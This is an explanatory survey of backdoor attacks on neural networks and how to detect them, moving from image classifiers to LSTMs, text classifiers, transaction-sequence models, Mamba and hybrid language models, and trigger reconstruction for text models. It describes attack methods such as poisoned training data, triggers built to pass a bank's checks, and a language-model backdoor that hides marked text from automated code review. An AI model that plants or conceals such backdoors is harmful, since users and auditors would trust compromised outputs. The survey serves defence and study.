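# Detecting backdoors in models that do not classify images: recurrent networks, text and document models, time-series forecasters and point-cloud networks

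## What is a backdoor, and how do defences for image classifiers look for one?

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has hidden in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern. On ordinary inputs the model performs about as well as one without a backdoor, so the usual check, measuring accuracy on test examples, does not reveal it. Neural networks consist of layers of simple numerical units ("neurons") and learn their behaviour by adjusting internal weights to fit training examples. Most organisations pay cloud services to train their models, download trained ones or collect training data from the open web, and an outsider can interfere at any of these points.

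Research on such attacks took off in 2017. Both the attacks and the defences began with image classifiers, networks that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list. Much of the later work on text, documents, time series and 3D scans builds on five image-classifier defences from 2018 to 2021. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2019 US army and intelligence research agencies were worried enough to start a detection programme, TrojAI.

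### A stop sign with a yellow sticker

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to find traffic signs in photographs from a car-mounted camera and sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They copied some of the training photographs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto the stop signs in the copies, labelled those signs "speed limit" and added the copies to the training data. The trained network classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean photographs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. They also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

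The yellow square is the *trigger*, the pattern that activates the backdoor. The *target* is the output the attacker wants, here the class "speed limit". Each altered photograph, with its false label, is a *poisoned sample*. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs that produce the target, here 90.3%. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, compute it on test samples from every class except the target class, because classifying a real speed-limit sign as "speed limit" is correct and doesn't show that the trigger worked.

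Guo and colleagues also define the poisoning ratio as the number of poisoned samples divided by the number of all training samples. This ratio can be tiny. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) cites an attack on CLIP, OpenAI's model for linking pictures with text, that needed only 400 poisoned pairs among 400 million.

Anyone who looks through the dataset may notice a false label, such as a stop sign labelled "speed limit". To avoid this, the attacker in a clean-label attack alters only pictures that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels correct.

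Two other attacks resemble backdoors. Ordinary data poisoning lowers a model's accuracy overall, which makes it easy to notice. An adversarial example is an input with a small perturbation, usually computed for that input alone, that fools a model nobody has tampered with. Attackers can also compute a single patch that fools such a clean model on many inputs, so the distinction between adversarial examples and backdoors is not sharp. Gao and colleagues liken such a patch to a "ghost" backdoor. A pattern that changes a clean model's output although no attacker planted it is called an *intrinsic backdoor*. Its form depends on the model, so an attacker cannot choose it as freely as a planted trigger, and it usually works less reliably.

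### Where a defender can act

A defender can examine the training data, the trained model or the incoming inputs, and Guo and colleagues group defences this way. Which of these a defender can examine depends mostly on who trained the model.

*Training-data filtering* means finding and removing poisoned samples before or during training. Only someone who controls the training can do it. If the attacker is the contractor who trained the model, the customer never sees a poisoned sample.

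*Model-level detection* means deciding whether a trained model contains a backdoor, without having seen the trigger. The defender usually has a small set of clean examples. Some methods also need the model's weights and internal activations, while others need only its outputs.

*Input-level detection* checks, while the model is in use, whether a particular input carries a trigger. The defender has an advantage here because an attacker must submit the trigger to use the backdoor. But the check must be fast, since one that delays a self-driving car's reading of a road sign is of little use.

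All detectors raise some false alarms on clean material and miss some tampered material, and reducing one kind of error generally increases the other. A defender may also skip detection and try to repair any suspect model as a precaution.

### Searching the finished model

The best-known model-level method is *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). Making a clean network classify every picture as "speed limit" takes a large alteration to the pictures, but a small sticker is enough in the backdoored network. The defender therefore measures, for each class, the smallest alteration that makes the network assign every picture to that class, and looks for a class where it is suspiciously small. Using optimisation to search for a pattern that would activate a suspected backdoor is called *trigger inversion*.

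A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel and sets how strongly the pattern covers the original picture x:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

Where m is 1 the pattern replaces the pixel, and where m is 0 the pixel stays as it was. Real triggers in the early attacks were all-or-nothing, but intermediate values make the formula differentiable, so that a computer can improve m and Δ step by step by following gradients. For each class t, the search minimises, over a set of clean pictures,

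loss(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

Here f is the network, and the loss shrinks as f assigns more of the altered pictures to class t. The term |m| is the sum of the mask values, roughly the number of pixels that the trigger overwrites, and λ sets how heavily the mask's size counts. Wang and colleagues adjust λ during the search so that more than 99% of the clean pictures end up in class t once the trigger is added. A network with ten classes yields ten masks, one for each class.

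The last step is to decide whether one mask is abnormally small. Wang and colleagues measure the spread of mask sizes with the *median absolute deviation*, because an outlier would inflate the standard deviation. This is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. The anomaly index of a class is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation. The constant makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations if the sizes are normally distributed. Under that assumption, an index above 2 marks an outlier with more than 95% probability, and only outliers on the small side count.

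In an invented example, a network's ten masks have sizes 20, 90, 95, 98, 100, 100, 102, 105, 108 and 110. The median is 100. The distances from it are 80, 10, 5, 2, 0, 0, 2, 5, 8 and 10, and their median is 5. The smallest mask therefore has an index of 80 / (1.4826 × 5), about 10.8, which is far above the threshold. The next smallest, 90, has an index of about 1.35, which is below it. The defender concludes that the network has a backdoor, that its target is the class with the mask of size 20, and that this mask and its pattern approximate the trigger.

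Wang and colleagues measured an index above 3 for each of six backdoored networks, which classified handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces, and below 2 for each of the matching clean networks. The test did not always single out the target class, and in a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes it flagged the target and 23 others. The search did not always recover the attacker's own trigger either, but detection needs only some small pattern that has the same effect. For the digit network the search found a slightly smaller version of the trigger in the right place (a mask of size 12, where the original had 16), but for one of the face networks it found a different pattern elsewhere in the picture, with a mask of size 311 where the original had 3,481.

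The search takes longer when there are more classes. Checking the network with 1,283 classes took 5.2 hours on one graphics processor. Stopping most searches early and finishing only the suspicious ones and a random sample cut this to 1.3 hours.

Wang and colleagues assume that the trigger is small, that most classes are free of backdoors and that the defender has some correctly labelled samples. The outlier test also requires more than two classes. With only two, both mask sizes are equally far from the median, so both get an index of 1/1.4826, about 0.67, whatever the network contains. The trigger must also have a fixed form. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that inversion methods of this kind look for a static pattern of pixels. A trigger may instead be a change in the style of the whole image, for example.

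A defender may prefer to repair a suspect model without first proving that it has a backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) describes a repair based on an observation from the earlier traffic-sign work: some neurons in a backdoored network stay dormant on clean inputs and fire only when the trigger appears. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activation and deletes neurons from one late layer, least active first, until accuracy on clean data falls too far. With a permitted loss of 4%, this pruning cut the success rate of a face-recognition attack, whose trigger was a pair of sunglasses, from 99% to zero, and that of an attack on a spoken-digit recogniser from 77% to 13%.

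Liu and colleagues then showed how to defeat their own defence. An attacker who expects pruning can delete the dormant neurons first, train the backdoor into the smaller network that remains, and then put the deleted neurons back as decoys for the defender to prune. When they tested this attack on the face network, accuracy on clean inputs had dropped below 23% by the time pruning weakened the backdoor.

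They therefore followed pruning with fine-tuning, which is brief further training on clean data. Fine-tuning alone can leave an ordinary backdoor in place, because it barely changes neurons that never fire on clean inputs, but pruning deletes those neurons. An attacker can evade pruning by hiding the backdoor in neurons that do fire on clean inputs, but fine-tuning can then alter them. The combination cut the attack success rate to zero for faces and to 2% for spoken digits, where fine-tuning alone had left it at 43.5%. For traffic signs, the rate fell only from 99% to 29%, in a harder setting where any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker. The researchers tested only convolutional networks, the standard design for images, and wrote that they could not be sure the defence applied to recurrent networks, which process sequences.

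### Testing an input as it arrives

A trigger that works on any picture must determine the network's prediction regardless of what else the picture contains. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) used this property as a test in *STRIP*. They planted a backdoor in a digit recogniser so that it would classify any picture with a small square in the bottom-right corner as a 7. They then superimposed other digits, one at a time, on a picture of an 8. The predictions varied from one blended picture to the next when the 8 had no square, but the network predicted 7 every time when the square was present.

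To run the test, the defender makes N copies of the incoming picture, blends each with a different clean picture from a held-out set and feeds the blends to the network. For each blend the network returns a probability yᵢ for every class i, and the defender computes the entropy of those probabilities:

H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ

Entropy is zero when the network puts all its probability on one class. With ten classes, it reaches its maximum, about 3.3, when they are all equally likely. The defender averages H over the N blends and raises the alarm if the average is too low. The formula measures how unsure the network is about each blend, not how much its answers differ between blends, so a clean network that confidently gave a different answer every time would also score low. In the experiments, uncertainty and varied answers occurred together, because blended pictures tend to confuse a clean network.

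The defender has no triggered pictures, so the threshold comes from clean ones alone. Gao and colleagues measure the average entropy for each of many clean inputs, fit a normal distribution to the results and set the threshold according to the false-alarm rate they can tolerate. In one test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, clean inputs had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. A 1% false-alarm rate gave a threshold of 0.28.

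At that setting, the test missed no triggered inputs on CIFAR-10 or on a set of German traffic signs. For the digit recogniser with the square, it missed 1.85%, which is higher than the paper's overall figure of "less than 1%". Ten blends were enough for the traffic signs, and the check took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction.

The trigger's size makes little difference to STRIP, which caught a semi-transparent Hello Kitty picture that covered the entire image. But the trigger must work on any input and still work after the blending. Gao and colleagues' threat model excludes triggers that work only on pictures from certain classes. They thought that a defender without triggered examples would probably miss such triggers.

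### Filtering the training data

A defender who controls the training can look for the poisoned samples. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search for them in the network's internal representations. Each layer turns a picture into a list of numbers, its *features*, and the later layers keep the information that helps tell classes apart. In a network with a backdoor, the trigger is extremely useful for this, so poisoned samples share a strong component in feature space that clean samples of the same class lack.

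The procedure begins with ordinary training on the suspect data. For each class, the defender then collects the features of all samples with that label and subtracts their average. A standard piece of linear algebra, singular value decomposition, gives the direction v along which the centred features vary most. Each sample's outlier score is the square of its projection onto v:

score = ((features − average) · v)²

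The defender removes the samples with the highest scores and retrains the model from scratch. To decide how many to remove, the defender guesses an upper limit, ε, on the number of poisoned samples. The algorithm then discards 1.5 × ε samples from every class, because the defender does not know which class is the target. With ε at 250 and ten classes, it discards 3,750 samples, most of them clean.

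Tran and colleagues also prove a condition that guarantees such a separation. Suppose a fraction ε of a class is poisoned (ε now stands for a share, not a count), and the clean and the poisoned features each have variance at most σ² in every direction. Then the top direction separates the two groups, except for at most a share ε of each, if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε. The distance needed for this guarantee grows as the poisoned share shrinks, and is about 11σ for 5% poisoning.

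The poisoned images did not stand out enough in the raw pixels for the method to work, but they did in the learned features. On CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class, 250 poisoned images were enough to plant a backdoor that worked about 90% of the time. After filtering and retraining, the network misclassified triggered images at a rate within one percentage point of a clean network's. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) still includes the method as a component, almost unchanged, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code.

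The speed at which a network learns samples can also reveal which ones are poisoned. Poisoned samples are easier to learn because a rule like "yellow square means speed limit" is much simpler than the differences between real road signs. In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with nine different attacks and tracked the training loss, which measures how badly the network fits each sample. For every attack, the average loss fell much faster on poisoned samples than on clean ones. For six of the attacks, the average loss on poisoned samples was almost zero after two passes through the data.

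Li and colleagues explain why discarding the low-loss samples does not work well. Poisoned samples have a lower loss only on average, so some keep a high loss and are not discarded, and certain attacks succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned samples. If the defender waits longer before discarding, many clean samples reach a low loss too.

Their method first widens the gap in loss between clean and poisoned samples. During early training, whenever a sample's loss drops below 0.5, the procedure raises it again. Clean samples stay near that level, but the loss on poisoned samples falls so quickly that it ends up below 0.5 anyway. The defender then isolates the 1% of samples with the lowest loss. These are usually only a small part of the poisoned data, and the network has already learned the backdoor by this time. So the later phase trains normally on the other 99% but raises the loss on the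 isolated samples, which breaks the link between trigger and target. Isolating 1% was enough even when half the training data was poisoned. The unlearning relies on the backdoor having one target class, and the isolation relies on the trigger being easy to learn. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker can hardly avoid using an easily learned trigger, since one that is harder to learn needs more poisoned samples or works less often.

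### What the methods take for granted

Several properties of image classification make backdoors easier to look for, and the five defences rely on them to different degrees. A pixel can change by any small amount, so gradients can guide a search, and blending two images produces another image. The model outputs one class from a short list, so a defender can check each class in turn. The typical trigger is a small patch that looks the same on every image. Training images are also separate from one another, so deleting one leaves the others intact.

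| Method | Continuous inputs | Few discrete outputs | Small trigger of fixed form | Independent samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse (model) | Yes, for the gradient search | Yes: one search per class, most classes clean | Yes, both small and fixed | Only a set of separate clean inputs |
| STRIP (input) | Yes, for blending | Yes, for the entropy over classes | Any size, but it must work on every input | Only a set of separate clean inputs |
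| Spectral signatures (training data) | No, it uses learned features | Yes, it compares samples within a class | Any size, but with a shared trace in the features | Yes, it scores and removes samples one by one |
| Fine-pruning (model) | No | Only an accuracy to monitor | No, but backdoor neurons must be dormant or change under fine-tuning | Only a set of separate clean inputs |
| Loss-based filtering (training data) | No | Yes, with a single target class | Any size, but easy to learn | Yes, each sample needs its own loss |

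## How does a backdoor work in a recurrent network, and what reveals it?

A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time, for example word by word. Its only record of what it has already read is a list of numbers, called the *hidden state*, that it carries from each step to the next. The image defences deal with inputs that a network receives all at once.

Most of the research on backdoors in recurrent networks uses the LSTM (long short-term memory), a design from 1997. Besides the hidden state h, an LSTM keeps a second list of numbers, the cell state c. At each step t it reads an input xₜ and computes:

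fₜ = σ(W_f xₜ + U_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)

iₜ = σ(W_i xₜ + U_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)

oₜ = σ(W_o xₜ + U_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)

cₜ = fₜ * cₜ₋₁ + iₜ * tanh(W_c xₜ + U_c hₜ₋₁ + b_c)

hₜ = oₜ * tanh(cₜ)

The weights W, U and b are learned in training. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, tanh maps it to a value between −1 and 1, and * multiplies two lists entry by entry. The forget gate f controls how much of each old cell value is kept at each step. The input gate i controls how much new material enters the cell, and the output gate o controls how much of the cell appears in the hidden state.

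The forget gate determines how long a trigger can have an effect. A value written to a cell shrinks to a thousandth of its size within ten steps if the gate stays at 0.5, but more than a third of it is left after a hundred steps if the gate stays at 0.99. A trigger early in the sequence can therefore affect the output much later, when the current input contains nothing suspicious. The trigger can also appear at any position, so a defender cannot look for a fixed patch in a fixed place. However, the hidden state gives the defender a step-by-step record of how strongly the network reacted to each piece of input.

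### An agent that stays switched

Yang, Iyer and colleagues (2019), in *Design of Intentional Backdoors in Sequential Models*, built a backdoor whose trigger needs to appear for only one step. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning (rewards for good outcomes) to cross a grid from the bottom to a destination at the top right while avoiding randomly placed holes. The agent could see only the 3 × 3 squares around it. The attacker wanted it to go to the top left instead whenever an orange patch had appeared in its view.

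Some training episodes were ordinary. In the others, the patch appeared at a random moment, and from then on the agent earned its reward at the attacker's destination. Since the patch vanished after one step, the agent could earn that reward only if its internal state recorded that the patch had appeared.

The researchers trained the agent on 17 × 17 grids with 30 holes and tested it on other layouts. On 19 × 19 grids with 38 holes, the backdoored agent reached the user's destination in 93.7% of trials without the trigger, compared with 95.2% for a clean agent. With the trigger, the backdoored agent reached the attacker's destination in 92.3% of trials. The backdoor was less reliable on small grids. On 7 × 7 grids with 7 holes, the triggered agent reached the attacker's destination in 54.9% of trials, perhaps because the cell state had too little time to settle.

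The backdoor also activated without its trigger. On an empty 23 × 23 grid, the agent still walked to the attacker's destination. Yang and colleagues traced this to a few of the network's cells, whose values drifted out of their normal range between steps 23 and 30. Such accidental activations mostly happened in surroundings very different from the training grids, so a user who tests an agent in unusual conditions has some chance of noticing a backdoor without knowing the trigger.

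To see how the agent stored the trigger, Yang and colleagues ran a clean and a backdoored agent 350 times each with and without the patch and recorded every unit. Some units did not react to the patch, and others jumped briefly and returned to normal. Only the backdoored agent had units that moved to a new level and stayed there for a long time, which the researchers call a *step response*. When they overwrote these units' values by hand, the agent changed its destination but still avoided the holes. This is good evidence that those few units held the agent's goal.

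Yang and colleagues therefore proposed, but did not build, a monitor that watches the agent's internal states as it runs and raises an alarm or resets the states when they leave their normal range. They expected that some clean agents would also need lasting shifts in these states (step responses), for instance to complete a long U-turn out of a dead end, so such a shift is not proof of a backdoor. Such a monitor can also react only after the trigger has appeared. They left open how to find the backdoor before deployment. Later researchers approached that problem by training a classifier on many clean and backdoored models.

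The attacker can also add a second trigger that switches the agent back to normal, or delay the change in behaviour until a critical decision. In either case, an investigator can learn little about the cause of the odd behaviour from the input at that moment.

### A trigger sentence anywhere in a review

An attacker needs less control to plant a backdoor in a text classifier. In *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*, Dai and Chen (2019) assumed an attacker who can add some training examples but knows nothing about the model. The model classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. The attacker inserted a harmless sentence such as "I watched this 3D movie" into negative reviews and labelled them positive.

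The attacker inserted the trigger sentence at random positions in the poisoned reviews, sometimes in the middle of another sentence. This made the reviews look clumsy, but it trained the model to respond to the trigger wherever it appeared, so the attacker could later put the sentence where it read naturally.

With 100 poisoned samples, equal to 1% of the training set, the attack success rate was 82.0% for a five-word trigger, 90.3% for ten words and 95.5% for fifteen. At 2%, the success rate was above 96% for all three trigger lengths. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed within about one percentage point of the clean model's 84.5%.

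### Finding the words that move the state

A year later the same two researchers, Chen and Dai, published a defence in *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020). They assume a defender who has the suspect training data and the model trained on it, but no clean data and no knowledge of the trigger or the target. Backdoor Keyword Identification filters the training data. Because a trigger must outweigh everything else in the text, at least one of its words should change the hidden state a great deal, and the method relies on this.

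The method gives each word wᵢ two scores. The first measures how far the hidden state moves when the network reads the word:

f₁(wᵢ) = ‖hᵢ − hᵢ₋₁‖∞

The symbol ‖·‖∞ stands for the largest change in any single entry of the list. For the second score, the defender deletes the word, runs the shortened text through the network and compares the last hidden state, h′, with the last hidden state of the full text, h_last:

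f₂(wᵢ) = ‖h_last − h′‖∞

The word's importance is f₁ + f₂. Computing f₂ takes an extra run of the model for every word, so the 25,000 IMDB training reviews, which average 231 words, need almost six million runs.

In an invented example, an attacker labels the review "Dull plot, the kettle sang, weak ending" as positive. The trigger is "the kettle sang". The network's hidden state has just two entries, both starting at 0.

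| Word | State after the word | f₁ | Last state without the word | f₂ | f₁ + f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | (−0.3, 0.1) | 0.3 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| plot | (−0.4, 0.1) | 0.1 | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| the | (−0.4, 0.1) | 0.0 | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| kettle | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.9 | (−0.5, 0.1) | 1.1 | 2.0 |
| sang | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| weak | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.1 | (0.7, 0.3) | 0.1 | 0.2 |
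| ending | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.0 | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.0 | 0.0 |

"Kettle" raises the first entry from −0.4 to 0.5. Without that word, the review ends at −0.5 instead of 0.6. The uneven scores within the trigger are realistic. For the trigger "time flies like an arrow", Chen and Dai found that "flies" and "arrow" scored high, while the other words scored about as low as ordinary words.

The defender keeps the highest-scoring words of each text as its keywords (five in the experiments) and enters them in a dictionary together with the text's label. For each pair of keyword and label, the dictionary records the number of texts that produced it, num, and its average score. The defender then ranks the pairs by

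g = average score × log₁₀(num) × log₁₀(s / num)

where s = (0.1 × n)² and n is the number of training texts. The middle factor pushes down words that score high in only one or two texts. The last factor pushes down very common words.

Suppose there are 10,000 texts, so that s is 1,000,000. "Kettle" is a keyword in 200 positive texts with an average score of 1.8, so its g is 1.8 × 2.30 × 3.70, or about 15.3. "Great" is a keyword in 2,500 positive texts with an average score of 0.7, so its g is 6.2. An odd surname that is a keyword in two texts has a higher average score, 2.6, but its g is only 4.5. "Kettle" has the highest g, so the defender deletes every text in which it is a keyword and retrains the model on the rest. In this example, the product of the two logarithms is almost the same for 200 texts (8.5) as for 2,500 (8.8), so the ranking of reasonably frequent words depends mainly on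 their average scores.

Chen and Dai tested the method with six trigger sentences on each of four datasets: IMDB reviews, encyclopedia entries from DBpedia, posts from 20 internet newsgroups and Reuters news reports. They poisoned between 2% and 4% of the data. In the table, recall is the share of poisoned samples that the method deleted, and precision is the share of deleted samples that were poisoned.

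| Dataset | Recall | Precision | Attack success before | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 98.0–100% | 90.4–99.6% | 98.0–99.8% | 9.7–14.7% |
| DBpedia | 97.5–100% | 98.9–100% | 97.4–100% | 0–2.1% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 91.8–99.8% | 99.6–100% | 92.6–96.5% | 1.0–2.5% |
| Reuters | 95.0–100% | 99.2–100% | 97.5–99.9% | 0.3–11.7% |

After retraining, most of the remaining attack "successes" on IMDB are probably ordinary mistakes, because a clean IMDB model also misclassified about 13% of reviews. Scoring pairs of neighbouring words instead of single words raised precision to at least 98%, but recall fell to 82.6% in the worst case, so it was not a clear improvement.

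The method always ranks some word highest, even when there is no backdoor, so a defender cannot use it to confirm that a dataset is clean. On unpoisoned data it deleted 0.9% of the IMDB samples, 2.0% of Reuters, 2.5% of 20 Newsgroups and 6.9% of DBpedia. Retraining then lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point on three of the datasets and by about three points on 20 Newsgroups.

### Triggers without a decisive word

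Chen and Dai assume that a trigger sentence has fixed wording and that a model has only one backdoor. All six trigger sentences and every model fit these assumptions. If an attacker planted two backdoors with different triggers, the method would delete the samples for the top-ranked keyword and could leave the other backdoor's samples in place.

A trigger does not have to contain fixed words. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes two such attacks. HiddenKiller paraphrases each text to follow a rare sentence pattern: a subordinate clause, a comma, then a subject and a predicate. StyleBkd rewrites texts in the style of the Bible or of poetry, with a success rate above 90%. Chen and Dai did not test such triggers, but their method should work poorly on them because the words that carry the pattern differ from one poisoned sample to the next. Deleting one word also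 usually leaves the pattern intact, so f₂ stays low. A conjunction such as "when" might recur often enough to reveal some of the poisoned samples, but the method would miss those that begin their clause with another word.

A customer who receives only the finished model needs a different approach, such as T-Miner, which generates candidate trigger phrases from the model itself.

### Bank transactions

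Banks use similar networks to predict, for example, which customers are about to leave. The input is a customer's history of card payments, with each payment represented only by a merchant category code that identifies the type of business. These codes work much like words in a text, and an attacker can add a few to the sequence by making payments.

In *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks*, Ermilova, Kovtun and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in four kinds of network, including an LSTM, that predicted customers' age group, marital status or whether they would leave. They added one or two rare codes to 10% of the training sequences and reversed the labels. Rare codes worked best, and an attacker using common codes needed four or five for the same effect.

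On the age dataset, where histories are 700 to 900 payments long, the LSTM's backdoor worked only if the codes were at the very end. On the departure dataset, where histories have at most 200 payments, it worked at every position tested. Ermilova and colleagues suspect the recurrent design is the cause. The lengths fit that explanation, since a longer history gives the forget gate more steps in which to erase the trigger.

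They also designed a backdoor to pass a bank's routine checks. The attacker starts from the clean model and retrains only the numbers that represent two rare codes. On any history without those codes, the altered model gives exactly the same output as the original. With the codes present, the LSTM gave the attacker's answer for 86% of customers when predicting marital status and 76% when predicting age, but only 53%, close to chance, when predicting departure. Tests on ordinary customers cannot expose this backdoor, but comparing the two models' weights would.

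The clean LSTMs were weak, with accuracies between 55% and 63% on tasks where guessing gives about 50%. Such low accuracy is easier to preserve than high accuracy. Ermilova and colleagues did not test a detector. Backdoor Keyword Identification could in principle score payment codes as it scores words, at least when the sequences are short enough to run the model once more for each payment.

### State-space models and hybrids

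Most large language models are transformers, which use attention: each position in the text can draw directly on every earlier one. State-space models such as Mamba return to a recurrent state because it makes long texts cheaper to process. Mamba's central update is

hₜ = Āₜ hₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜ xₜ

where Āₜ plays the part of the LSTM's forget gate and both matrices depend on the current input. Hybrid models combine such layers with attention layers.

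Very little research deals with detecting backdoors in these models, and most studies of the attacks concern image classifiers. Wu and Zhang (2025), in *BadViM*, explain that a single triggered patch tends to fade from the state as Vision Mamba reads the rest of the image. They instead spread a faint pattern over the whole image, so that every step renews the signal. Their attack reached success rates above 99% on Vision Mamba, and the rate stayed above 98% when patches were dropped or shuffled or the image was compressed. *Exploring Robustness of Visual State Space model against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) also favours a trigger that recurs in every patch, and found state-space models about as robust as transformers but less robust than similar networks without the state-space part. *BadScan* (2024) puts the backdoor into the model's architecture, so retraining the weights does not remove it.

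Two studies from 2026 examine the state of language models directly, although they concern attacks on clean models. Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, showed that a short string can overwrite most of what Mamba's state holds. They asked models true-or-false questions about research abstracts placed before the string. On a scale from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect answers, Mamba scored 0.24 without a string and 0.09 on average with one. SmolLM3, a transformer of similar size, stayed close to 1. The large hybrid Jamba also stayed close to 1 when the strings were plain sentences, but its score collapsed when the strings were optimised with access to a model's internals.

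The same group then built *CLASP* (Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder, 2026), an input-level detector. It runs each document through Mamba and passes the outputs of Mamba's layers to a small classifier, which flags suspicious words. The group tested it on 2,483 résumés with 15 attack strings. Its document-level F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 99.3% when it had trained on the same strings and 82.2% on the group of strings least like its training examples. They did not test it against attackers who know about it. The classifier also learns from examples of the attack, which a defender facing an unknown planted trigger does not have.

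*What the Model Cannot See* (Russinovich, 2026) tests detection of a planted backdoor in two hybrids, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-Coder-80B. The backdoor makes the model ignore any text between two marker strings, which could hide a security flaw from an automated code review. An auditor who knows the markers can put a fact between them and ask the model about it. An auditor with access to the model's internals can also measure the attention from later words to the marked text, relative to an equally long stretch just before it. This ratio was about 1.6 in both clean hybrids and about 0.0002 in the backdoored ones.

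Marked text can still influence the answer when attention to it is low. In a weaker version of the backdoor, attention to the marked text dropped sharply, yet Qwen3.5-4B still retrieved 46% of the facts hidden there. The facts reached the answer through the recurrent state, which the attention measure does not cover. The stronger version blocked this path and was also easier to detect from its attention.

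The attention test needs a candidate trigger. When Russinovich screened 192 possible pairs of markers on backdoored models with about 4 billion parameters, the true pair ranked first every time. A search that started without the true pair never found it.

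## How can a trigger made of words be reconstructed from a model?

A defender cannot search for trigger words the way Neural Cleanse searches for pixel patterns, because text is discrete and there are too many phrases to try.

Language models read text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and convert each token into a list of numbers called its *embedding*. An optimiser can adjust an embedding in small steps, following gradients until the model chooses the target class. But only the embeddings of tokens in the vocabulary correspond to text. The optimised embedding usually lies between these, and the nearest real token may have no effect on the model.

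The defender could instead try every phrase. BERT, a widely used language model from 2018, has a vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens, which allows

30,000³ = 27,000,000,000,000

triggers of three tokens. A computer that tested a thousand phrases per second would need 30 seconds for the single tokens, ten days for the pairs and more than 850 years for the triples. Many newer models have larger vocabularies. With 150,000 tokens, there are 3.4 quadrillion triples.

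### Searching for words with gradients

Researchers proposed three ways around these obstacles in 2021 and 2022, all for classifiers with a short list of classes.

T-Miner (Azizi and colleagues, 2021) trains a second network to generate possible triggers. According to *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), this generator receives a random sentence and learns to change it as little as possible while making the suspect model assign it to the target class. T-Miner collects the words the generator introduces. Some will be ordinary words that favour the class, so T-Miner compares the suspect model's internal representations of the candidates and treats the outliers as trigger words.

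The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how PICCOLO (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reconstructs a trigger word. PICCOLO represents the unknown word as a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary. Gradients cannot pass through the step that splits words into tokens, so PICCOLO replaces that step with matrix multiplications that give the same result for real words. The defender inserts the unknown word into sample sentences and adjusts its probabilities until the model misclassifies the sentences. The words that end up with high probabilities are the suspected triggers.

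These suspects are often only fragments of the trigger. If the trigger is "the kettle sang", the search may find only "kettle", which may flip too few texts on its own to show that the model has a backdoor. PICCOLO therefore also tests how sharply the model discriminates between texts with and without each suspect word, by checking whether its internal representation of a text encodes the word's presence and whether the final classifying layers rely on that information. A clean sentiment model is unlikely to rely on "kettle" in this way, because the word has little to do with sentiment.

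The TrojAI report gives results for 3,839 models (1,907 clean and 1,932 backdoored) from three rounds of the TrojAI competition and two attacks without fixed trigger words. PICCOLO reached an AUC of about 0.9. The AUC is the probability that a random backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

DBS (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) also mixes the whole vocabulary, but controls how mixed the candidate may be. Each token i has an adjustable score zᵢ, and its weight in the mixture is

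wᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

The candidate embedding is the sum of all token embeddings, each multiplied by its weight. The number T is the *temperature*. In an invented vocabulary of three words with scores 2, 1 and 0, the weights would be:

| Temperature | kettle | river | window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |

At a high temperature the search moves easily, but it may settle on a blend of words that doesn't correspond to any text. Lowering the temperature makes the result almost a single word, but it also gives the loss many local minima, so the search tends to stop at a real word that works badly as a trigger. DBS changes the temperature during the search, lowering it to narrow the candidates. The reasoning is that the true trigger is a single real token at each position, so it should remain the best solution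 at every temperature. DBS then uses the lowest loss the search reached to decide whether the model has a backdoor.

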